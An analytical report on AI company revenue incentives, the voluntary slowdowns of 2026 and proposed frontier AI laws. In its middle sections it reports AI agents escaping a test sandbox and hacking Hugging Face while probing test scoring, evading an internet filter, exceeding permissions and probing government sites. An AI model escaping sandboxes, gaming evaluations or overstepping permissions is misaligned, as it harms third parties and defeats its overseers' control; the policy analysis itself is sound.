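OpenAI announced its rules in January 2026, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI to Show Ads in ChatGPT for Logged-In U.S. Adults* (2026), and began testing in the United States in February. Babel's *OpenAI почала тестувати рекламу в ChatGPT. Як це працюватиме* adds some of the details:

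- Labeled ads appear below the answers, and advertisers can't pay to change what an answer says.
- Only adults on the free plan and the cheap Go plan see ads.
- No ads appear near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics.
- Advertisers don't see conversations, only totals such as views and clicks.
- Free users can refuse ads if they accept fewer messages a day.

Mediafax's *Reclamele din ChatGPT au ajuns la un ritm de 1 miliard* reported in August that ChatGPT ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, less than 200 days after the tests began. Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026) reported that by October 21 ads were running or about to launch in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had bought them.

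Advertisers have already influenced the product. The Tech Portal's *OpenAI to invite more advertisers, expand ChatGPT ads* (2026) describes their complaints in March that they couldn't tell whether the ads worked. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools* reports that by October OpenAI had connected ChatGPT's ads to outside services that track sales and had announced ads with pictures. It was also testing agents sponsored by businesses. None of this breaks the January rules, but an agent that works for a sponsor is much closer to the conversation than a labeled ad underneath it.

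OpenAI also said in January that it doesn't optimize ChatGPT for the time people spend on it. This is the most important of its promises and the hardest to check, because outsiders can see whether an ad is labeled but not how OpenAI weights its reward signals.

Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads, and mocked ads in chatbots in its Super Bowl commercials. The promise allows Anthropic to change its mind if it explains why. Keeping Claude free of ads costs Anthropic less than the same policy would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic earns most of its revenue by charging for use and has far fewer free users to pay for. The promise is still an example of a company competing for customers by being more trustworthy, and customers can easily see whether Anthropic keeps it.

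### What each kind of revenue rewards

| Source of revenue | What brings in more money | What it rewards in the assistant | What it neglects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | Customers who keep paying | Being useful and pleasant | Unwelcome advice |
| Business contracts charged by use | More work given to the model | Accuracy and following instructions | People affected by the work who aren't customers |
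| Advertising | More conversations, especially about things to buy | Holding attention and encouraging purchases | The user's time, and advice to buy nothing |

A company that sells flat-fee subscriptions would like people to value the assistant without using it too much, while one that sells ads wants them to keep talking. Suppose each message costs half a cent to answer. A subscriber who sends 1,000 extra messages costs the company $5. If ads bring in one cent per message, the same 1,000 messages from a free user earn the company $5 after costs. The contrast is weaker in practice, because people who use an assistant every day are also less likely to cancel. Advertising also pays for access for people who couldn't afford a subscription, which is OpenAI's main argument for it.

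Business customers are the best argument that commercial incentives improve AI. A programmer soon finds out whether code runs, and praise won't make up for code that doesn't. RLHF can teach a model to flatter, but it has also made models more reliable, safer and much easier to sell. In 2022 OpenAI used it to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. Raters preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, and the trained models made up facts less often.

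Consumers reward quality too. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o, and by more than they preferred the less sycophantic chatbot to the more sycophantic one. The newer model was, if anything, better at moving people away from their initial leanings.

### Harms that buyers notice and harms they don't

Customers can punish a company for a harm if they notice it, know which product caused it and can switch to another. The harm from the April 2025 update met all these conditions, and OpenAI withdrew the update without any regulator asking. The conditions also hold when an assistant invents court cases or deletes files. Competition should reduce these failures, and companies that fix them first will earn more.

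Flattering advice in a private quarrel is less likely to draw complaints, because the user thinks it is good advice. Many of the people who talked to the approving model in Cheng and colleagues' experiments described it as objective, fair or honest. The other person in the quarrel, who never gets an apology, isn't a customer and may not know that an AI was involved. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, and they are probably right about this sort of harm.

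Slow harms are also hard to notice. A four-week study of 981 people couldn't settle whether heavy use causes loneliness, so a single user has very little chance of working it out. Courts can deal with some of the worst cases, and Yang and colleagues mention lawsuits against OpenAI after deaths that people linked to sycophancy. But a lawsuit requires a victim who can show what happened, and most people who become slightly more stubborn because of an assistant will never know it.

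This matters much more if people do a large part of their thinking with such assistants for decades. Suppose an assistant with 1.2 billion users has a slant that changes the minds of one user in 200 on some public question. It would move 6 million people in the same direction, and none of them could detect the slant from their own conversations. Human advisers also have biases, but there are many of them, and their biases partly cancel out.

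If assistants keep bringing up arguments their users have neglected, as they did in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people will be better informed and a little closer to agreement, which would help a society decide what to do about AI. But neither subscriptions nor advertising directly pays a company for this. If assistants flatter their users instead, people could keep all their formal rights and still become worse at noticing their mistakes, including mistakes about how much to trust AI companies. That would make it harder to reach a plural world in which people keep real influence, even if every assistant did what its developer intended.

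In April 2025 OpenAI changed ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week, and reversed the change in about five days. Being able to change an assistant that quickly is very useful for correcting mistakes, but it would be just as useful to an owner or a government that wanted to influence what those people think.

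## The voluntary slowdowns of 2026

OpenAI withdrew its flattering update because customers noticed the problem. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also held back work that no customer had complained about, most of it between July and November.

A company that wants to slow down can keep a finished model from customers, stop its own researchers from using it, or delay training the next one. Keeping a model from customers costs revenue but needn't slow development, because staff can keep using it. Anthropic did this with its Mythos model. The blog Tech Trenches dates the delay from February to June and quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The US government forced other delays. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic suspended two newer models for several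 weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, according to OpenAI's incident report, AI agents that the company was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running programs and using tools. These agents were taking a cybersecurity test in a sandbox, an environment that OpenAI had meant to seal off from the internet. Nolan reports that they found a previously unknown vulnerability that let them out, then used stolen credentials and further exploits to get into Hugging Face's live systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

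OpenAI said at first that the models were trying to get the answers to the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scoring worked. METR counted about 1,200 agents, which exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. According to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the incident and cut non-public information, though researchers said that the main conclusions remained.

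The damage was small, but companies race partly because they disagree about the danger, and this was evidence all of them could see. On July 28 employees of rival companies published their petition for an international framework as an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow the whole frontier deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. They didn't ask any company to slow down, so signing didn't put their employers at a disadvantage.

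### OpenAI's pauses

Reuters reported that OpenAI said on August 7 it couldn't rule out that the hacking ability of its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached "critical", the highest risk level in its safety policy. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On August 18 it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Greg Brockman says in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that the company also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint.

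OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, six days after that large run restarted. Its rivals had kept releasing models. Trade sites such as 9to5Mac and iClarified recorded SpaceX's Grok 4.6 on August 12, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on September 2. Anthropic had also made a smaller pause. After its models broke into three outside organizations during misconfigured tests, it announced on August 31 that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

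OpenAI's second pause was broader than its first. On September 20 an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run, and within days said it would pause "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead attributed the pause to a series of incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites. The accounts could both be true if the September incident added to existing concerns and prompted the decision. The press described this as a pause in training, but OpenAI's wording could be read as allowing training without tools to continue. On that reading, the pause would not cover most pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI made the restart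 depend on its own confidence in new safeguards.

The most expensive publicly known step of the autumn was OpenAI's decision to shelve the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within what it had permission to do, Reuters reported on September 28, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's annualized revenue was then flat through October and November, which could be explained by the missing flagship or by stronger competition. Development continued in some form, since a graph that OpenAI published in November includes GPT-6.2 and a further internal model, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

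OpenAI had ordinary business reasons for these pauses. An agent that attacks strangers can bring lawsuits and investigations, and few companies would buy one that ignores its instructions. So the pauses show that the usual pressures on a company can make it stop after a visible accident, but they're weaker evidence that a company will stop before one.

### Amodei's essay and the White House Accord

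On September 12, between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capability. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also thought a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

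Amodei thought that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. Models then could barely deceive anyone or act by themselves, so researchers couldn't learn much from them about how a dangerous model goes wrong. Today's models can do both, he argued, and even an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. His argument addresses the concern, from Gan's model, that a delay is useless if safety researchers learn nothing during it.

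He proposed three steps: embedded evaluators in every frontier company, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. It didn't promise to train or release anything more slowly, and it released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later.

OpenAI promised to match Anthropic on evaluators. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI business also supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, opposed it. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noted that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September.

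On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (SpaceX's AI business) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It gives no clear instructions for how the outside reviews should work and, as Gan noted, does not address the speed of AI development. The next day, Google announced its new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, though it restricted access at first.

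### How much access the evaluators got

Amodei had promised evaluators access like an employee's and the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic also pays for the work directly. A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that nobody should assess a developer they have other significant business with.

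On October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have company staff watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all of its talks, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over whole reports.

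Anthropic's terms had improved by October 15. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees had company laptops, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly disagree with.

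Anthropic has kept most of its promise, but only METR got these terms. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, needs permission to publish. Evaluators on a middle tier will be able to publish without approval but will see less than METR does. thezvi calls the original commitment excellent but says it has "not entirely survived contact with reality".

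Six people may also be too few. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell, a security specialist. He compares the six with the teams of resident examiners at large banks and expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with documents.

### Anthropic's own speed

METR had also been investigating how fast Anthropic was improving its models, under a separate, earlier arrangement. It worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29 and published its conclusions on November 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration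 to AI's help with research, but this share was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause.

The evidence behind the estimate is uneven. Progress on Anthropic's own index of test scores has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Such tests favour work that is easy to check, so they may exaggerate real progress. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times.

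Amodei had therefore called for a slowdown while his own company was accelerating. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training in July, August–September and September–October. The last was finished around or after the date of his essay, which makes the acceleration hard to dismiss as a lag. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

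Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Both reasons are plausible, and outsiders can't tell how much each influenced the decision.

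The redactions matter because, three days before the report, Anthropic had told investors that no model had crossed its scaling policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the report and the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed that threshold.

### Pachocki's thresholds

A shared limit on capability needs a shared way to measure it. On November 22, Pachocki proposed one in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or piece of a word. Log-perplexity is the average penalty for being surprised by the token that actually comes next:

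*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*N),

where *p*₁ to *p*N are the probabilities that the model gave to the *N* tokens that appeared. A model that always predicted the next token with certainty would score zero. The last column below converts each score into the model's typical (geometric average) probability for the right token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it | Typical probability |
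|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation | 37% |
| 0.91 | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| 0.76 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68–0.70 | Further "transformative capabilities", of an unknown kind | About 50% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour much better. Developers now monitor a model mainly by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and he expects this method to become inadequate. One possible milestone would be a successor to it.

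Small differences on this scale separate a chatbot from a research mathematician, so a limit set slightly wrong could allow or forbid a great deal. Perplexity also doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. As thezvi notes, OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A perplexity limit would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years. Pachocki's figures also come from predicting OpenAI's private code, so rivals can't run the same test. He concedes the first of these problems and says that developers would have to find a way to compare their models.

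OpenAI put itself at some disadvantage by publishing the figures, because they help competitors see where it stands. But IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that the plan doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. And OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year.

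### The announcements of November 30

Eight days later, in the second of his two essays, Amodei announced that Anthropic had itself delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which he wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied by January.

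Anthropic also adopted a rule to wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Research on safety, alignment and security is exempt. Amodei called the rule experimental and wants Congress to require a much longer wait from every frontier developer.

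On the same day, OpenAI published a post by Altman and Brockman calling for limits on how smart superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) can become relative to humans. They argued that even perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They also wanted developers to prove that they had adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. The first test would focus on whether people can monitor the model. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. OpenAI added no new pause to the one in September, which it said had come at a "real competitive cost". It also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing what standards its rivals followed. Mint's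 *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI's argument that shared standards would stop careful companies from being at a disadvantage.

| Step | Trigger | Length | What could continue | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Training not aimed at a release | No evaluator had standing access yet |
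| OpenAI's September pause | An agent got past an internet filter | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards | Less capable models, perhaps training without tools | Terms for evaluators were still under negotiation |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its permissions in tests | Open-ended | Work on later models | Anyone could see that it didn't come out, but only OpenAI saw the tests |
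| Anthropic's pretraining delay | A higher standard for security and alignment | At least six weeks | Other research, later stages of training and releases | METR's six staff, in principle |
| Anthropic's waiting rule | Risk of recursive self-improvement | 14 days per frontier model | Safety, alignment and security research | Anthropic has named nobody |

Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic could know the pretraining delay happened. This is slightly overstated, because a training schedule isn't among the things Anthropic keeps from METR. But METR would have to check the schedule and publish what it found. Until then, "from November to January" could mean a delay of anywhere from one month to three.

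Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asks whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and would now spend its computing power on the later stages anyway. This is a fair question, because Anthropic finished training three models between July and October. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, replies that the essay includes other sacrifices, such as moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

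### What six weeks costs

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is 46% of a three-month lead, so he is right if the speed of pretraining determines how fast everything else moves. If Anthropic is only a month ahead, the delay would put it behind its nearest competitor. The delay would shrink a lead of six to 12 months over Chinese developers by 12–23%.

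But six weeks of progress at the frontier's usual rate is only 1.6 points on Epoch AI's index, less than the margin of error on a single model's score. Anthropic also loses less than six weeks of progress if its researchers keep finding better methods and improving existing models during the delay. Even if it stopped all progress for six weeks and then returned to twice its old speed, it would still advance about 1.77 times as fast over the year as it used to.

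The 14-day rule slows research even less. If a new model lets researchers work 10% faster than the last one did, going without it for two weeks loses them about a day and a half of work. The rule would matter more if each model were much more helpful than the last, which is the situation it is meant for.

OpenAI's pauses in the autumn further reduce the relative disadvantage of slowing down. Two companies slowing down within months of each other looks a little like the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. However, neither company made its delay conditional on the other's, and Google and the Chinese developers had made no matching promise.

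### The share price on November 30

Anthropic's shares closed at $106.45 that day, up $14.57 or 15.9%, according to WPXI. Reports of a smaller rise refer to earlier in the day. Tech Trenches gives about 7% for the morning, and finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026) gives 10.5% for around midday. The shares had opened at $96.71, 5% above Friday's close of $91.88.

Monday's rise in Anthropic's shares doesn't show that investors reward restraint, or even that they don't mind it. The delay was already public, because Anthropic's prospectus of October 26 had mentioned putting off pretraining "for more than a month", as Tech Trenches found. The shares had also risen about 11% on the previous trading day, before the essay was published. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) lists other possible causes of Monday's rise: rumours of strong November revenue, reports of a coming announcement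 about encryption, and the company's entry into MSCI's global share indexes, which forces funds that track those indexes to buy. Security companies' shares jumped too, with Cloudflare up 11.8%, according to *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026).

The rally continued after the essay was no longer news. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that by December 3 the shares had risen for six sessions in a row and reached a record $122.18, up from a low of $73.85 on November 25. In a stock this volatile, one day's rise is almost no evidence of the essay's effect.

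### Restraint, marketing or protection

Tech Trenches makes the best case that Anthropic's warnings are marketing, by noting that the company keeps issuing them around the time of product launches and financing. Amodei's September essay appeared the day after news of the company's plans to go public, and the November one came 11 days after the listing. A reputation for caution may well help to sell shares. But by November 30 the company already had the money from its offering, and a higher share price could no longer increase that amount. Employees could still gain from a higher price, because about 303 million of their shares become eligible for sale from December 15, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 10.9%*. There were also so many launches and deals that year that almost any publication date would have looked suspicious.

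The charge that an established company wants protection from newcomers applies to the laws Anthropic asks for, since a rich company can bear testing and waiting periods more easily. It doesn't explain Anthropic's own delay, which burdens nobody else. Securing the weights does have a commercial use, however, because a stolen model is a loss to Anthropic's shareholders as well as a danger to the public.

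Chinese state media make a broader accusation. In Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), the analyst Zhang Xiaorong calls the slowdown campaign a way for front-runners to turn short-term leads into "lasting institutional barriers". The newspaper has its own interest here, and praises China's open models as the alternative. But it is partly right, because Amodei says openly that he wants democracies to stay ahead, and he supports limits on China's access to advanced chips while asking China to slow down too. If this worked, it would make loss of control less likely and help the United States keep its lead. Keeping that lead would help avoid a reckless race, but it would be bad for anyone who fears rule by one state. A delay by Anthropic alone would reduce the lead, so the accusation fits the proposed agreement much better than the delay.

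These motives can coexist, and the delay probably involved some real restraint that was also convenient. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed can't settle the matter, because a drop from 2 to 1.77 would be too small to detect within a range of 1.3 to 3. Direct records would be more useful. METR could compare the original training schedule with the actual one, and check whether the computing power and staff freed by the delay went to safety or to other capability research. Companies that mainly want protection would likely resist rules that burden them more than their smaller rivals, while companies that mainly want to keep America dominant would likely refuse a limit that China could verify and that applied equally to both countries.

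The best early test of restraint will come in January, when Anthropic will have to decide whether its security and alignment are good enough to start pretraining. A competitor may have just released a stronger model. If Anthropic delayed again under those conditions, and METR confirmed the reason, that would be much better evidence of restraint than the first six weeks.

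## Laws that would bind every developer

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down in 2026 without knowing whether their rivals would do the same. A binding rule is a limit that a law or verified agreement enforces on every competitor. It changes the incentive because a company that complies no longer loses ground to one that refuses.

The two-company game used earlier shows roughly how large a penalty has to be. At a 10% risk of disaster, a company gains 22 by racing against a rival that holds back, and 27 by racing against one that also races. An average penalty of more than 27 therefore makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does. If the regulator catches only half of all violations, the fine has to be more than 54, which is more than a company earns by obeying. A rule with small fines and few inspectors doesn't bind anyone. A government that can block a model has an easier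 job, because it can remove the gain from racing instead of fining companies for it.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

US antitrust law makes it risky for companies to bind each other by contract. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat agreements to fix prices or restrict output as illegal in themselves, and judge most others by weighing their effects on competition. A company can face a criminal fine of $100 million, and its executives up to ten years in prison. Customers can sue for three times their losses.

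Good intentions are a poor defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that competitors can't defend themselves under antitrust law by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The case for AI developers agreeing to slow down rests on a similar argument, so it could fail for the same reason.

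| What the companies do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| One company slows down alone | Very low, because there is no agreement |
| Several jointly ask Congress for a speed limit | Very low, because the law protects petitioning the government |
| They share safety research or agree on tests | Usually low, if they keep prices and product plans out of it |
| They agree on a capability limit or a date before which nobody releases | High, because a court could call it a restriction of output |

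In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed coordinated pausing, which falls between the last two rows. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses and tells the others, who pause related work too. They all resume once they have adequate safeguards. The pause could be voluntary, agreed between the companies, ordered by an auditor they all hire, or required by law. A pause that responds to a specific danger is easier to defend than a general slowdown, and an independent auditor reduces the need for rivals to discuss their plans. But if developers sign contracts that let the auditor stop all of them, they have still agreed with each other to stop, so only a legal requirement clearly removes the antitrust problem.

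Government involvement can reduce the antitrust risk of an agreement, depending on its form. The Justice Department can state in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge the agreement, although customers could still sue. The Defense Production Act goes further and gives companies an antitrust defence when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has formally sponsored. Encouragement from officials isn't enough. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in a 1940 price-fixing case against oil companies. So a signing ceremony like the one for the White House Accord wouldn't by itself protect companies that later agreed on a pace.

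### What is already law

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes all three as transparency legislation and says Anthropic helped pass them. The European Union's AI Act requires more. The last column of the table below compares the maximum fines under three of these laws with Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about $184 million a day.

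| Law | Main duties | Highest fine | Time Anthropic needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 8 to 23 minutes |
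| EU, AI Act | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents, keep models secure | 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more | 18 hours |

None of the three laws limits how fast companies can develop AI or gives victims a new right to sue for damages. California doesn't require an outside audit, while the EU can evaluate a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Starting December 9, 2026, a separate EU directive makes software companies liable for defective products.

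The EU's fine looks small because it is based on the previous year's revenue. Anthropic earned $4.59 billion in 2025, so a 3% fine is $138 million, while 3% of its 2026 revenue would be at least $1 billion. Such a fine is weakest when a company is growing very fast, which is also when a race is most intense.

If holding back a model costs $1 billion a month, none of the state fines would be large enough to make a company wait. The state laws do make accidents harder to hide, and regulators and courts can hold a company to the safety framework it publishes.

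### Amodei's five principles

In June, Amodei argued that transparency was no longer enough and that regulators should treat frontier models like aircraft, with mandatory tests and the power to keep a dangerous one from flying. His November essay goes further. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) set out the five elements he wants in any law:

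1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as before a release. It discloses serious incidents publicly.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a release, and also internal training or use, through "a well-defined administrative process".
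3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them, much as large banks admit supervisors.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training, a company can't use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Safety and alignment work could get narrow exemptions.
5. **Pacing.** An agency sets capability thresholds and the safeguards that each one requires. It blocks models that pass a threshold without them.

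HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile summary, adds that the agency could substantially lengthen the wait and could block a model under the fifth principle even if no disaster was imminent. Amodei prefers this approach to a cap on computing power.

The waiting period is the most original of the five, and simple algebra gives a feel for what it does. Suppose AI does all the research, and progress is proportional to the capability of the best model that a company may use for it. Without a wait, capability grows at some rate *k*. With a wait of length τ, researchers use a model that is older by τ, so the growth rate *g* satisfies

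*g* = *k* × *e*^(−*g*τ).

The table gives the resulting time for capability to double, depending on how fast the loop would run without a wait.

| Wait after training | Slow loop | Fast loop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 1 month |
| 14 days, Anthropic's own rule | 12.3 months | 1.3 months |
| 90 days | 13.9 months | 2.4 months |
| 9 months | 17.2 months | 4.3 months |

A 90-day wait hardly slows progress if AI improves itself slowly, but cuts the speed by more than half if AI improves itself very fast. Someone who doubts that recursive self-improvement will ever take off therefore has little reason to oppose the rule. But in the fast case, even with the wait, capability doubles every ten weeks and grows more than 30-fold in a year. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI makes this objection in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), calling the proposed waits "too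 fast" and saying that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The agency's power to lengthen the wait matters more than the 60 or 90 days in the statute.

Risk assessments are easier to evade. thezvi doesn't know how to specify a risk report that xAI or Meta couldn't game if they wanted to. He notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's law alongside its scaling policy. He worries that companies will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real".

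### The AI Futures Project's plan

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, whose numbers Gan used, offered a more detailed plan in the week after the July open letter. Their *How to pace the US frontier* describes four options, roughly in order of difficulty.

| Option | Example of the rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers | Companies can stockpile data for later, and people can keep improving efficiency |
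| Shares of computing power | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes early, when models are less dangerous |
| Older models only | AI may help with AI research only if it finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk cap | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | It depends on judgment, so companies and politicians can lean on the assessors |

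The second option leaves 5% for capability research. Regulators can't easily tell safety research from capability research, so the Project would have companies publish the code and results of everything they do with the 25%. A company that used it to make its models more capable would then be funding research that its competitors could also use. The Project assumes that some capability progress would still occur, equivalent to another 5% of computing power. In Gan's formula, cutting the research share from 50% to 10% would lengthen the takeoff period from 18 months to about 28.

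The Project considers the risk cap the best option if a government can run it well. Several outside organisations with employee-level access would each estimate the chance that a company causes an irreversible catastrophe over a coming period. A weighted average of their estimates would be the company's official risk, and the government would set the maximum. Companies would then have a reason to slow down when that reduces the danger, to choose a safer but less efficient design, or to take a misbehaving model out of use.

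In the Project's example, an unregulated takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending with AI irreversibly taking over. The cap reduces this to around 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. The Project gives these numbers only "for the sake of example", so the fall to 40% is an assumption about how much the available time can improve safety, not a forecast of the law's effect.

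With three frontier companies, the Project translates a combined risk of 40% over 17 months into an average of roughly 1% per company per month. Without the cap, each company's risk would be about 2.5% a month. But if safer methods stretched the takeoff to 30 months, a steady 1% would add up to 60%, and keeping the total at 40% would require a cap nearer 0.6%. A monthly cap doesn't limit the total, so the regulator would also need to cap the combined risk over the whole period.

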